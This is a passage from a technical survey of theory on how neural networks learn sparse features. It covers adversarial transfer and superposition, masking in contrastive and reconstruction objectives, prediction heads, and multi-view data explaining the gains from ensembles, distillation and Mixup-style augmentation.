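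Adversarial attacks transferred more often between separately trained networks that arranged their features alike. When the inputs were uncorrelated, the arrangements differed and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. Correlations that forced nearly the same arrangement in every network raised this to 98 per cent. With as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

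They then inserted bottlenecks into image classifiers and used the overlaps between the final layer's class directions to predict how an attack on one class would affect the scores of the others. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.89 when the bottleneck had two dimensions. With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, even though attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

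### Observations that would separate the explanations

Some findings fit all these explanations. In a 2019 experiment that Gorton and Lewis cite, researchers perturbed images towards a wrong class, labelled them with that class and trained a new network on them. The network classified clean images correctly, as expected if the perturbations contained weak but genuine features. The same result would occur in the sparse-coding task if the noise is small, because such perturbations would teach a new network the direction Mu, which also predicts the correct label on clean inputs.

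Measuring the overlap between weight vectors also doesn't show whether the atoms themselves overlap or share neurons. In the worked example, any two neurons with different atoms have a cosine of about 0.02 because they share the mixture. Purification would lower this overlap even though the atoms are orthogonal and every atom has its own neuron.

Interventions on the network or the data are more informative, because the explanations then lead to different expectations.

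| Test | Dense mixture | Weak features in the data | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training with room for every feature | Still vulnerable | Still vulnerable | Robust |
| Clean training on data without weak, dense features | Still vulnerable | Robust | Vulnerable if room is still short |
| Adversarial training of a clean-trained network | Main directions stay | Robust features replace weak ones | Fewer features per dimension |
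| Transfer between networks that arrange features differently | Succeeds | Succeeds if both learned the weak features | Mostly fails |

The existing results on the first test use different definitions of an adversarial example, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Allen-Zhu and Li keep the original label and treat the perturbation as noise, and they prove near-zero robust accuracy for a network with room for every atom. Stevinson and colleagues recompute the true label from the perturbed input, and they found no adversarial examples once their network had enough dimensions.

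The difference is large in the worked example. The attack changes each coefficient by only 0.00008, but over a million atoms this moves ⟨u, z⟩ by 83. Recomputing the label from the perturbed coefficients would flip it too, so the attack would no longer count. The two results therefore do not contradict each other, and a proper comparison would have to apply the same definition to both tasks.

Attacks succeed on image classifiers with ten dimensions for ten classes, which is evidence that superposition in the final layer is not the only cause of adversarial vulnerability. Superposition in earlier layers could still contribute, but nobody knows how many features those layers represent. One could extend the experiment by adversarially training classifiers with bottlenecks of different widths and tracking individual neurons well past the point where Allen-Zhu and Li stopped. If the neurons keep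 their main directions even in the widest networks, that would favour purification. If they turn towards different features and clean accuracy falls at the same time, Li and Li's explanation would fit better.

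## Contrastive learning: how augmentation steers a network to the sparse features

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. The developer makes two altered copies of each input, such as two crops of the same photograph, and trains the network to respond similarly to both and differently to other inputs. The alterations are called augmentations. The two copies form a positive pair, and copies of different inputs form a negative pair. The task itself does not favour atoms, because the network can identify an input by its noise just as well. Wen and Li (2021) prove in *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* that, in a sparse-coding model, the augmentation determines whether the neurons learn the atoms or the noise.

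### The loss and the data

The network has the same mirrored neurons as in Allen-Zhu and Li's supervised proof, each now with its own threshold. Instead of adding up their responses, it outputs the whole list f(x) = (h₁(x), …, h_m(x)). The similarity of two inputs is s(x, x′) = ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩. For a positive pair x⁺, x⁺⁺ and negatives x₁, …, x_N, the loss is

−τ log [ e^{s(x⁺, x⁺⁺)/τ} / (e^{s(x⁺, x⁺⁺)/τ} + Σₙ e^{s(x⁺, xₙ)/τ}) ],

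where the constant τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. With τ = 1 and 100 negatives of similarity zero, the loss is 4.6 if the positive pair also has similarity zero, and 0.005 if it has similarity 10. In each similarity, gradient descent treats the second output as fixed.

The inputs follow x = Mz + ξ, where the dictionary M has D orthonormal atoms in d ≫ D dimensions and so is far from overcomplete. Each coefficient in z is nonzero with probability of order (log log D)/D, and the nonzero values are 1 or −1. The noise ξ is Gaussian with variance of order √(log D)/D in every direction.

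Take D = 1,000 atoms in d = 10⁶ dimensions, with all constants equal to 1. An input then has about two active atoms and a signal of length 1.4, while its noise has length 51. Along any one atom, however, the noise is only about 0.05, and an active coefficient has size 1. As in the supervised task, neurons with thresholds can separate active coefficients from noise, but a linear readout adds up too much noise.

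### What the mask does to the noise

Wen and Li's augmentation is a random mask that assigns each coordinate to one of two copies by a coin toss, sets it to zero in the other copy, and doubles the values that remain. The copies have no nonzero coordinate in common, so their raw inner product is always zero. Learning depends instead on whether a neuron responds to both copies in the same way.

A neuron with weights M₁ and no threshold responds to either copy with z₁ plus a little noise. This is because the theory assumes that no coordinate of an atom is much larger than 1/√d, which is 0.001 here, so each half of the coordinates contains about half of the atom's squared length, and the doubling makes up for the missing half. The product of the two responses is about 1 when the atom is active, which happens with probability 0.0019. The noise adds nothing to the product on average, because the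 two copies contain independent noise values. The average product is therefore practically zero for a neuron perpendicular to all the atoms.

| Direction of the neuron | Average product, same input twice | Average product, two masked halves |
|---|---|---|
| An atom | 0.0046 | 0.0019 |
| A noise direction | 0.0026 | 0 |

Early in training, while the thresholds are zero, each step of size η multiplies a neuron's overlap with a direction by about 1 plus η times the table's value for that direction. With the mask, the overlaps with atoms grow and the overlaps with noise directions do not change. A random weight vector starts with a thousandth of its squared length in the span of the atoms, and after about 1,800/η steps that share reaches half.

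Wen and Li call this principle feature decoupling. The augmentation removes the correlation between the two copies' noise but preserves the correlation between their signals, so the network can match the copies only through the signal. The mask does this because the data model assumes that each atom is spread over many coordinates and that the noise does not take related values across many coordinates. If an atom were a coordinate axis, the mask would give it entirely to one copy, and the average product of its signals in the two copies would be zero, as it is for the noise. If the noise took related values at many coordinates, it would survive the mask just as the atoms do.

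### The theorems with and without augmentation

Without augmentation, the network can solve the contrastive task using noise alone. In the example, the noise vectors of two different inputs have a cosine of about 0.001, while two copies of the same input have identical noise. Atoms are less useful for telling inputs apart because two inputs may share one. Wen and Li prove in their first theorem that when a network is trained on unaltered copies, with a number of negatives polynomial in D, the contrastive loss approaches zero, but the network's output for x points in almost the same direction as its output for the noise ξ alone. The cosine between the two outputs is within 1/poly(D) of 1.

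Such a representation is useless for predicting anything about the atoms. Wen and Li freeze the network and fit a linear layer to predict ⟨u, z⟩, whose sign was the label in the supervised task. The squared error stays above a positive constant however many labelled examples the layer gets. (For predicting the sign of ⟨u, z⟩, the paper gives an accuracy that tends to zero. That cannot be literally true, since reversing every prediction would then make nearly all of them correct.)

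This theorem describes the limit of large D, and the example may not behave that way. In the table, an atom's overlap grows 1.7 times as fast as a noise overlap even without the mask. The noise dominates at first because its directions outnumber the atoms by 999 to 1. At these rates, the atoms would make up half of a neuron's squared length once the noise overlaps had grown about 110-fold. A network with small enough initial weights might therefore learn the atoms without the mask. The atoms' advantage in growth rate disappears in the limit, since log log D grows more slowly than √(log D), but it is still 16 per cent for 10¹⁰⁰⁰ atoms.

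The second theorem covers training with the mask. The network has m = D^1.01 neurons, and the result holds from about D^1.01/η to D^1.99/η steps. During this period, each neuron again consists of a bounded number of atoms plus small components, which now lie along noise directions as well as the other atoms. Combined, the small components make up a vanishing share of the neuron's length. For every atom, at least one neuron has that atom as its only large component, and the cosine between the two approaches 1, so training achieves neuron-level recovery without labels. A linear layer on top then needs only D^1.001 labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, to predict ⟨u, z⟩ with near-zero error and its sign with nearly 100 per cent accuracy.

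### From the span of the atoms to single atoms

During the growth described above, a neuron's overlaps with the atoms keep their initial proportions, because all atoms are equally frequent and so all the overlaps grow by the same factor. The neuron becomes selective in a second stage, for which Wen and Li set the thresholds by hand. They raise each threshold from zero to √(2 log D/D) times the length of the neuron's weight vector, and then increase it further as the weights grow. In the example, the first nonzero value is 0.12 times the length, while a typical overlap is about 0.03 times the length. Only unusually large overlaps continue to grow, so the random initial weights determine which atoms a neuron keeps, as they do in training with labels. In the last stage, the push from the negative pairs balances the pull from the positive ones, and the weights settle.

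A contrastive neuron can learn an atom whether its initial overlap with that atom is positive or negative, whereas a neuron in supervised training fails to learn it if the overlap has the wrong sign. The contrastive neuron is in effect trained by its own response to the other copy. If its overlap with an atom is negative, its responses to the two copies are both reversed, so their product is still positive and the overlap becomes more negative.

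How the thresholds would change if they were trained remains open. Wen and Li report that on synthetic sparse-coding data, trained thresholds rise with augmentation and fall without it. This fits the theorems, but the proof still imposes the step that separates the atoms rather than deriving it from training.

### Colour as the noise of photographs

Wen and Li looked for feature decoupling in image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with no augmentation, with random crops, or with crops and colour distortion. Without augmentation, the weights moved away from their random initial values, but the learned patterns were meaningless and the representations were dense. With crops alone, some recognisable features appeared alongside a dense mixture of colour features. Adding colour distortion removed part of that mixture, and the image representations then formed separable clusters. Neurons in the second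 to fifth layers of AlexNet also fired more sparsely. In networks trained with labels, neurons fired sparsely whatever the augmentation.

Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour unless the augmentation distorts the colours. The experiments therefore support the general principle, but they are weaker evidence for the data model, because the theorem's noise is independent across coordinates, whereas colour often extends over a whole image and would survive the random mask. Wen and Li's supervised networks also learned many more colour features than the contrastive ones, which suggests that colour helps to distinguish the CIFAR-10 classes. Whether a feature counts as noise therefore depends on the augmentation the developer chooses.

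### Why the outputs of most contrastive networks can be rotated

*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general argument against expecting contrastive training to single out individual features. Most contrastive losses depend on the outputs only through inner products such as ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩, and applying the same rotation to all outputs leaves these unchanged. So if f is a best solution, any rotated version of it is too, and each coordinate of the rotated output can mix several of the original ones.

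Wen and Li's loss has this property too, yet their neurons align with atoms because of the thresholds. A rotation turns the outputs into mixtures of thresholded responses, which a single layer of such neurons generally cannot compute, whatever its weights. Many practical networks, however, end in a linear layer, which can perform any rotation, so the argument applies in full to their outputs.

Wang and colleagues remove the ambiguity by passing the outputs through a ReLU, so that none can be negative. Suppose two inputs have outputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which is ruled out by the negative entry. But outputs of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) could still rotate a little in either direction without any entry becoming negative. The uniqueness theorem therefore assumes that each hidden class contains at least one input that belongs to no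 other class.

The data in this theorem consist of hidden classes instead of sums of atoms, and the two members of a positive pair are independent draws from the same class. For the loss

−2 E⟨f(x⁺), f(x⁺⁺)⟩ + E⟨f(x), f(x⁻)⟩²,

where x⁻ is an unrelated input, the best nonnegative outputs are the probabilities that the input belongs to each class, up to order and scale. This is an identifiability result, and it leaves open whether gradient descent reaches the solution.

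In experiments, about 90 per cent of the nonnegative outputs were zero for any given image. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Wang and colleagues measured how much information each output carried that the others did not. The top 100 outputs scored 3.87, against 0.69 for ordinary contrastive learning. Averaged over all outputs, the scores were 0.48 and 0.47, so the improvement was confined to a minority of them.

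Two later papers connect this work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Sparse CLIP* (2026) adds a ReLU and many more output dimensions to CLIP, a contrastive model of images and captions, and describes the result as close to an SAE without a decoder. It also reports that nonnegativity does not give a satisfactory dictionary unless the dictionary is also large enough. *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025) adds a contrastive term to an SAE's loss and cites the uniqueness theorem as a guarantee that the latents are identifiable. As written, though, the term pairs each code with itself. Without augmentation, every input is its own hidden class, so the unique solution has one output per input. That solution is identifiable but contains no shared features. The measured benefit, fewer latents that never activate, does not depend on the guarantee.

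### Mismatched pairs and rare features

When a model learns from images and captions, the caption replaces the second masked copy. A correct caption decouples the pixel noise, which has no counterpart in the words, but wrong captions can introduce spurious correlations. If captions often mention a boat when the photograph shows only a beach, the coefficients of the image atom for beaches and the text atom for boats have a positive average product, and training pulls the two atoms' representations together.

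In *Contrastive Learning with Data Misalignment*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues study two nonlinear encoders trained jointly on such data and prove that training amplifies the features that images and texts really share. The workshop version, *Theoretical Guarantees and Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning*, adds that misaligned pairs lead to mixed representations. Mixed features can thus come from pairing errors as well as from the accidents of initialisation described earlier.

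Wen and Li also assume that all atoms are equally frequent. An atom's growth rate is proportional to its frequency, so small differences compound. In the example, by the time an ordinary atom's overlap has grown 32-fold, the overlap of an atom half as frequent has grown less than sixfold. *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data* examines unequal frequencies for Transformer-based encoders. Common features, rare features and noise follow different dynamics over three stages of training, and the rare features make it harder to separate true features from noise. Pruning the network restores some of the lost performance.

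### Hiding part of the input from a reconstruction loss

Masking can also repair a method that reconstructs its inputs. *Hiding Data Helps* (Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that fits a dictionary with more atoms than the true one, since the right number is rarely known. The usual loss is the squared error of the best reconstruction with k atoms, and the true dictionary may not minimise it if the data are noisy. A large enough dictionary can include close approximations to all combinations of two true atoms. The learner can then use k atoms to approximate a combination of 2k true ones, and it uses the spare capacity to fit the noise.

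Chidambaram and colleagues prove that such a dictionary beats the true one by an amount of order kσ², where σ² is the noise variance per coordinate, even though its atoms stay a fixed distance from the true ones on average. Unlimited data and a stronger signal do not help. However, for bounded codes their construction needs on the order of D²d atoms, or about four million for D = 200 and d = 100.

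The remedy is to infer the code from some of the coordinates and measure the error on the rest. Noise in the visible coordinates carries no information about noise in the hidden ones, so fitting it does not reduce this error. As the signal grows, the masked loss of the true dictionary approaches the lowest possible value. The true dictionary is therefore nearly optimal, but other dictionaries might be equally good, and the theorem does not establish which one training would find.

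In simulations, the problem appeared with far smaller dictionaries than the theorem requires. Chidambaram and colleagues used 200 true atoms in 100 dimensions, with five active at a time and noise of about the same norm as the signal. They fitted dictionaries of 200 to 1,000 atoms to 1,000 inputs. With the ordinary loss, training moved every dictionary of more than 200 atoms further from the true atoms. The masked loss used codes inferred from 90 coordinates and tested them on the other ten. With this loss, training that started from sample inputs improved every dictionary except the largest, which had as many atoms as there were inputs. When the noise was very small, both methods recovered the atoms almost perfectly. A standard SAE is also scored on the same coordinates it receives as input, so it could fail in the same way on noisy activations.

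The advantage of masking doesn't depend on sparse codes. In *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026) study linear reconstruction of data with a shared hidden feature and noise that is stronger in some coordinates than others. Without a mask, the method finds the directions of greatest variance, which a few very noisy coordinates can dominate. With a mask, it predicts the masked coordinates from the visible ones. Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that this recovers the feature in cases where the unmasked method fails, using a number of examples proportional to the dimension. In some cases, using more distinct masks per example reduces that number.

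*Towards Understanding Why Mask-Reconstruction Pretraining Helps in Downstream Tasks* (2022) comes closest to neuron-level recovery. It assumes multi-view data, in which most examples carry several features that each suffice to classify them. After the network is trained to reconstruct masked inputs, its neurons together capture every feature useful for classification, and each neuron captures at most one.

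### Learning without negative pairs

Some methods drop the negative pairs and train the network only to respond alike to two copies of an input. A network could satisfy this by giving every input the same output. Normalising each output to a fixed variance rules that out, but all the neurons could still learn the same feature. In practice, developers avoid this by adding a prediction head, a small extra network that transforms the output for one copy before the comparison. Its success is puzzling, because the head could leave the output unchanged.

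*The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Wen and Li, 2022) analyzes a model of data with two features, one strong and one weak. Each input consists of many patches. Several contain one of the two features and the rest contain noise, and the augmentation divides the patches between two copies. The neurons cube their inputs, so early in training a neuron's small overlap v with a feature of strength α grows at a rate proportional to α⁶v⁵. If the strong feature is ten times as strong as the weak one, a neuron learns the weak one first only if its initial overlap with the weak feature is about 32 times its overlap with the strong one, which is true of roughly one neuron in fifty.

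Without a prediction head, Wen and Li prove, all neurons learn the strong feature unless their number is at least of the order of the ratio between the two strengths. With a head and two neurons, one neuron learns each feature. The head works in two steps:

1. After the first neuron has learned the strong feature, the head quickly begins to copy that neuron's response into the second output. Wen and Li call this substitution.
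2. The second output now contains the strong feature already. If the second neuron learned more of it, the output's variance would rise, and the normalisation would cancel most of the gain. Learning the weak feature has no such cost, so it now grows faster. Wen and Li call this acceleration.

The second step also requires gradient descent to treat the other copy's output, which doesn't pass through the head, as fixed. Afterwards the head goes back to leaving the outputs unchanged.

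Experiments with image networks partly confirm this account. A linear head initialized as the identity worked about as well as the usual nonlinear one, and its off-diagonal entries rose and then fell during training, although they did not always return to zero. The proof covers only the case of two neurons with a head and noise perpendicular to both features.

The networks with and without a head both come within 1/poly(d) of the lowest possible loss, even though one has a neuron for each feature and the other has missed the weak feature. We therefore cannot tell from the final loss which features a network has learned.

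## Multi-view data: why one network learns only some of the features

In *Feature Purification*, every atom influences the label, so an accurate network has to respond to all of them. Real images often contain more evidence than a classifier needs. A photograph of a car may show headlights, wheels and windows, any one of which is enough to recognise it. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) models this redundancy and proves that a network trained on labels learns only about half of the features. The network's random initial weights determine which half.

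### The multi-view model

The model has C classes. Each class has two features, which are vectors of length one, and all 2C features are orthogonal. An input consists of C² patches, each a list of d numbers, like the small squares of an image. A feature that occurs in the input occupies a few patches of its own, and each of these has the form

x_p = z_p v + traces of other features + Gaussian noise,

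where v is the feature and z_p ≥ 0 its strength. The remaining patches contain only traces and noise.

Most examples are multi-view, which means that both features of the class have a strength of at least 1, summed over their patches. Some features of other classes also occur, with a strength of at most 0.4. The remaining examples, a share μ of the total, are single-view. One of the class's two features, chosen at random, has a strength of at least 1, and the other is nearly absent. (In this section μ is a proportion, not a measure of coherence.)

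In the notation x = Mz + ξ, the dictionary has D = 2C atoms in d ≫ D dimensions, so it is not overcomplete. Each patch with a feature is roughly a 1-sparse input. Unlike in the earlier models, the codes depend on the class, and the two atoms of a class usually occur in the same example. However, they occupy different patches, so the patches still determine both atoms, and non-identifiability does not explain why a trained network might lack one of them.

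The network has a separate group of neurons for each class, and the score of class i is

F_i(X) = Σ_r Σ_p σ(⟨w_{i,r}, x_p⟩),

where r runs over the neurons in the group and p over the patches. The function σ is a smoothed ReLU, proportional to the fourth power of small positive inputs and linear for larger ones. The fourth power suppresses the traces, which would swamp a linear classifier as the noise did in the earlier models. With 100 classes, 10,000 patches that each contain 0.001 of a wrong feature add up to 10, while the true signal is about 1.

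### A toy case with four features

Let v₁ and v₂ be the features of class 1, and v₃ and v₄ those of class 2. In each class, 80 per cent of the examples contain both features at strength 1, 10 per cent contain only the first, and 10 per cent only the second. Every example also contains one feature of the other class at strength 0.1. Training then goes through three steps:

1. One feature per class pulls ahead, because a small lead in initial overlap widens under the fourth power. Suppose the winners are v₁ and v₃.
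2. The network now classifies 90 per cent of the examples correctly, namely those with both features and those with only the winner. These examples soon stop contributing to the gradient. The loss weights each example by the probability that the network gives to the wrong class, and when the correct score leads by 10, this is about 0.00005. Most of the examples that contain v₂ are in this group, so they no longer push any neuron towards it.
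3. The remaining 10 per cent contain v₂ without v₁, or v₄ without v₃. The network memorises them by the noise peculiar to each one. Training accuracy reaches 100 per cent, but new examples have different noise, so test accuracy stays at 90 per cent.

The toy case does not show why the network fails to learn the missing feature from the last 10 per cent of examples. In the formal model, such examples are scarce. The training set contains C^1.2/μ examples. For 100 classes and μ = 1 per cent, that is about 25,000, or 250 per class. Only two or three of those 250 are single-view, and only about one lacks the feature that the network has learned.

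Adding neurons does not solve the problem. The theorem allows up to C neurons per class, but once some of them detect v₁, the gradient from most examples vanishes for the whole group. In *Feature Purification*, by contrast, a wide enough network ends up with a neuron for every atom.

### How quickly an ensemble fills the gaps

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained separately from different random initial weights. If each network is equally likely to learn either of a class's two features, L networks all miss a given feature with probability 2^−L. The table applies this to 100 classes with 200 features in total.

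| Networks in the ensemble | Chance of missing a given feature | Expected number missed out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 2 | 25% | 50 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6.3 |
| 7 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

The ensemble size needed to cover every feature therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. The ensemble must be larger if networks learn one feature of a class more often than the other. If each network has a 90 per cent chance of learning the first feature instead of the second, ten networks all miss the second with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and it takes 44 networks to bring this below 1 per cent.

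### What soft labels add

Knowledge distillation trains a new network to match the output probabilities of an existing model, its teacher, on the same training examples. These probabilities are called soft labels. If the teacher is an ensemble, the new network can learn the features it would have missed with ordinary labels.

An image of class 1 might contain v₁ and v₂ at strength 1 and v₃ at strength 0.1. An ensemble that has learned all four features scores the two classes in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A network that has learned v₄ but not v₃ gives class 2 a score of zero, so it must learn to respond to v₃ to match the ensemble on such images. The ordinary label gives class 2 a probability of zero, so under that label any response to v₃ in this image increases the error.

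The network can thus learn v₃, the missing feature of class 2, from images of class 1. Such images are plentiful, since v₃ appears faintly in half of the class 1 images, whereas only 10 per cent of the class 2 images contain v₃ without v₄. They also still contribute a gradient after the network classifies them correctly, because the scores still don't match.

In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network with the same architecture as the student. In the version that Allen-Zhu and Li analyse, two networks first learn separately from the labels, and then one continues training to match the other. This student keeps its own features and adds the other network's. Since each network independently learns half of the features, the student ends up with three quarters of them on average, as an ensemble of two would.

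### The theorems and the CIFAR-100 results

The theorems hold with high probability when the number of classes is large enough. All the networks and ensembles they cover classify the training set perfectly. The table lists the proved test errors next to accuracies that Allen-Zhu and Li measured using the image network ResNet-28-2 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Training | Proved test error | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
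|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.49μ to 0.51μ | 76.4% |
| Ensemble (ten networks in the experiment) | At most 0.01μ | 81.1% |
| One network distilled from the ensemble | At most 0.01μ | 79.0% |
| One network after self-distillation | At most 0.26μ | 78.1% |
| Ten networks trained jointly as one | No theorem | 73.2% |

Half of the single-view examples lack whichever feature of their class a single network learns, so its error is about 0.5μ. Self-distillation has an error bound close to μ/4, the error when a quarter of the features are missing, under the extra assumption that the two features of a class are about equally strong. The formal theorems bound the error of the ensemble, and of the network distilled from it, by 0.001μ.

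These results describe the limit of a very large number of classes. In the main text, the "nearly absent" feature of a single-view example has a strength of about C^−0.01, where C is the number of classes. This is 0.95 for 100 classes and falls to 0.1 only at 10¹⁰⁰ classes. The appendix allows a wider range of strengths.

The most informative measurement is that training all ten networks as one gave lower accuracy than training a single network. If the ensemble did better simply because it has ten times as many weights, joint training should have worked at least as well as the ensemble. In a few much wider networks, joint training gained up to half a percentage point over a single network but remained well behind the ensemble. The multi-view account explains this, since ten jointly trained networks share one loss, and a feature learned by any of them removes the gradient for the rest.

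In the kernel regime, where features stay fixed, Allen-Zhu and Li found the opposite pattern. With one such model on CIFAR-10, the ensemble reached 73.3 per cent accuracy and joint training reached 74.7 per cent. Distillation reached 68.8 per cent, no better than the best single model's 69.2 per cent. A kernel ensemble gains from combining more random features, which a single kernel model cannot acquire.

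Two results count against the more familiar explanation that averaging cancels random errors. The accuracy of single ResNet-28-2 networks varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, so the ensemble was not making up for a few bad networks. On synthetic Gaussian inputs, single networks varied more, but ensembles brought almost no benefit.

The theory also predicts that ensembling helps distilled networks less than ordinary ones, because each distilled network has already learned most of the features. As predicted, averaging ten distilled ResNet-28-2 networks raised accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 4.8 for ordinary ones.

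### Splitting the channels

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for redundant features inside a trained network. They froze the lower layers of a ResNet and treated the output channels of an intermediate layer as a new input. They then trained fresh upper layers on all the channels or on a fraction of them.

The new networks reached 76.1 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 with all 32 channels of a ResNet-28-2, and 70.8 per cent with four channels each. Combining eight of the four-channel networks, each trained on a different four channels, gave 78.8 per cent, close to the 80.3 per cent of an ensemble whose members used every channel. In a much wider ResNet, discarding seven eighths of the channels lowered the accuracy of single networks by only about one point.

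Each of several separate parts of the representation is therefore enough for classification, as multi-view data would require. But different channels may carry overlapping versions of the same feature, so the test does not establish that the photographs contain distinct features. It also does not show that a network trained on all the channels ignores some of them. Heat maps of ten separately trained networks highlighted different parts of the same car, which is more direct evidence on that point, but they cover only a few images.

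### The challenge from repeated self-distillation

If self-distillation adds features, repeating it should add more. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Revisiting Self-Distillation* by running three rounds on CIFAR-10, with each student as the teacher of the next. They used two architectures, with and without strong data augmentation, and three weightings of true and soft labels. Accuracy rose in every round in only two of the twelve settings. In a typical ResNet18 run without augmentation, accuracy was 95.57 per cent before self-distillation and 95.80, 95.58 and 95.62 per cent after the successive rounds.

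The multi-view account predicts shrinking gains. Suppose every student combines its teacher's features with an independent half of its own. The share of features it misses falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, so each gain is half the previous one. After a first gain of 0.2 points, the second would be about 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from random variation in three runs. Allen-Zhu and Li report that repeated self-distillation brings only very small further gains.

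However, accuracy fell in the second round in all six settings without augmentation, which shrinking gains cannot explain. The drop was about 0.2 points in five of the settings. These losses undid most or all of the first round's improvement. With augmentation, accuracy rose in the second round in three of the six settings. So at least without augmentation, students do not seem to accumulate features in the way the theory describes.

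Pham and colleagues also object that students distilled from ensembles never matched their teachers. The ResNet-28-2 results show the same gap, with 79.0 per cent for the student and 81.1 for the ensemble. The theorem gives teacher and student the same bound, so it doesn't explain the gap. But students improved as the ensemble grew, which fits the idea that larger ensembles pass on more features.

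Their alternative explanation is that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. On CIFAR-10, the first student's minimum was flatter than its teacher's, but later rounds brought no consistent change. In a counterexample from their appendix, which uses house-number photographs, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.9 against 95.2 per cent) but slightly worse on both measures of flatness. Neither explanation accounts for all the results, but both could be partly right, since a network with more features might also reach a flatter minimum.

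### Ensembles of language models

Some of the same effects occur in language models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on a fixed set of 200 million tokens (words or parts of words). They extrapolated that a single model's loss would approach 3.43 as its size increased, and that the loss of an ensemble of 300-million-parameter models would approach 3.34 as members were added. An ensemble of three was enough to beat the limit for a single model. A single 300-million-parameter model distilled from an ensemble of eight kept 83 per cent of the improvement. Self-distillation also helped.

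Kim and colleagues cite multi-view data as the explanation but do not test it. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that averaging can reduce the loss even for models that have learned nothing, so lower loss alone would be weak evidence for this explanation. But accuracy also improved. After further training on mathematical text, an ensemble of eight models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.8 per cent for one model. It is still unknown whether the models in these ensembles had learned different features.

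### Augmentations that restore missing features

A single network can also learn the missing features without a teacher if one feature per class is not enough to fit the training data. Mixup creates such data by blending two examples and their labels. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies equal blends, where the target probability is one half for each of the two classes. In the paper's data, every example contains both features of its class, and the stronger one feature is, the weaker the other.

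A linear version shows why equal blends help. Let an input be βv₁ + (1 − β)v₂, with β between 0.1 and 0.9, and let inputs from the other class have the same form. A network that responds only to the first feature of each class, with weight 10, gives a score of 9 when β = 0.9 and 1 when β = 0.1. Both scores are positive, so ordinary training can reduce the loss by increasing the weight. If we equally blend an input with β = 0.9 from one class and an input with β = 0.1 from the other, the scores become 4.5 and 0.5, and the network assigns probabilities of 98 and 2 per cent instead of the target 50 and 50. With a weight of 10 on both features, every input scores 10 and every equal blend of two classes scores 5 for each, which gives the target probabilities.

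For a nonlinear network like the one above, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that ordinary training learns exactly one feature for nearly all classes, while Midpoint Mixup learns both for every class. They count a feature as learned if the network still classifies correctly when the other feature is replaced by zeros. To test this on photographs, they assigned each class a second class, attached an image from that second class to each training image, and removed the attached images at test time. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training had an error of 69.3 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent for Midpoint Mixup and 53.4 per cent for standard Mixup, which uses random proportions.

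Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*, return to the model with single-view examples. They prove that augmentations that sometimes remove a feature, such as cropping or blanking out part of the image, make the network learn both features of every class. Removing one feature turns a multi-view example into a single-view one. Examples that require the feature the network would otherwise not learn then become too common for it to memorise.

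Li and colleagues prove a theorem about Mixup that seems to contradict the earlier one, but the two cover different kinds of blending. They show that blending alone makes responses stronger and more resistant to noise but leaves accuracy on clean data unchanged, with one feature per class still missing. Their assumptions require the original image to dominate the blend. For features of strength 1, its share must exceed 70 per cent, which rules out equal blends.

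Their experiments on CIFAR-100 agree only partly with this distinction. The image network DenseNet-121 reached 73.8 per cent accuracy without augmentation, 75.6 with Mixup, 77.8 with random cropping and 79.6 with both. Under this distinction, Mixup should not have improved accuracy on clean data, yet it did, and in a second architecture it helped more than blanking out part of the image. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to resistance to noise, which would mean that ordinary test photographs resemble the noisy data in their model.

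In the original ensemble experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li trained their ResNets with random crops and blanked-out squares, yet ensembles still gained almost five points. If these augmentations had restored all the missing features, ensembles would have gained little. The augmentations may remove whole features too rarely, or ensembles may also help for other reasons.

### Features that are rare instead of redundant

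A network can also miss a feature because it is rare. Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, give each example only one feature of its class, one patch of strong noise and several patches of weaker noise. The network learns a common feature faster than it memorises the strong noise, but it learns a rare feature more slowly. Before it can learn the rare feature, it has already fitted the examples containing that feature by memorising their noise, and little gradient remains.

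Oh and Yun compare three methods. Suppose the common, rare and extremely rare features occur in 80, 15 and 5 per cent of examples, as in their simulation:

- Ordinary training learns only the common features and guesses on the rest, for a test accuracy of 90 per cent.
- Cutout, which blanks out patches, sometimes removes the strong noise and lets the network learn the rare features too. Accuracy rises to 97.5 per cent.
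- CutMix, which pastes patches from one example into another and mixes the labels in proportion, learns all the features and brings accuracy close to 100 per cent.

CutMix works because the mixed label depends on how many patches come from each example, regardless of what the patches contain. Therefore, at the minimum of the loss, every patch of a training example contributes equally to the output. This includes the noise patches, so the network memorises noise along with the features.

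### What omission means for recovery

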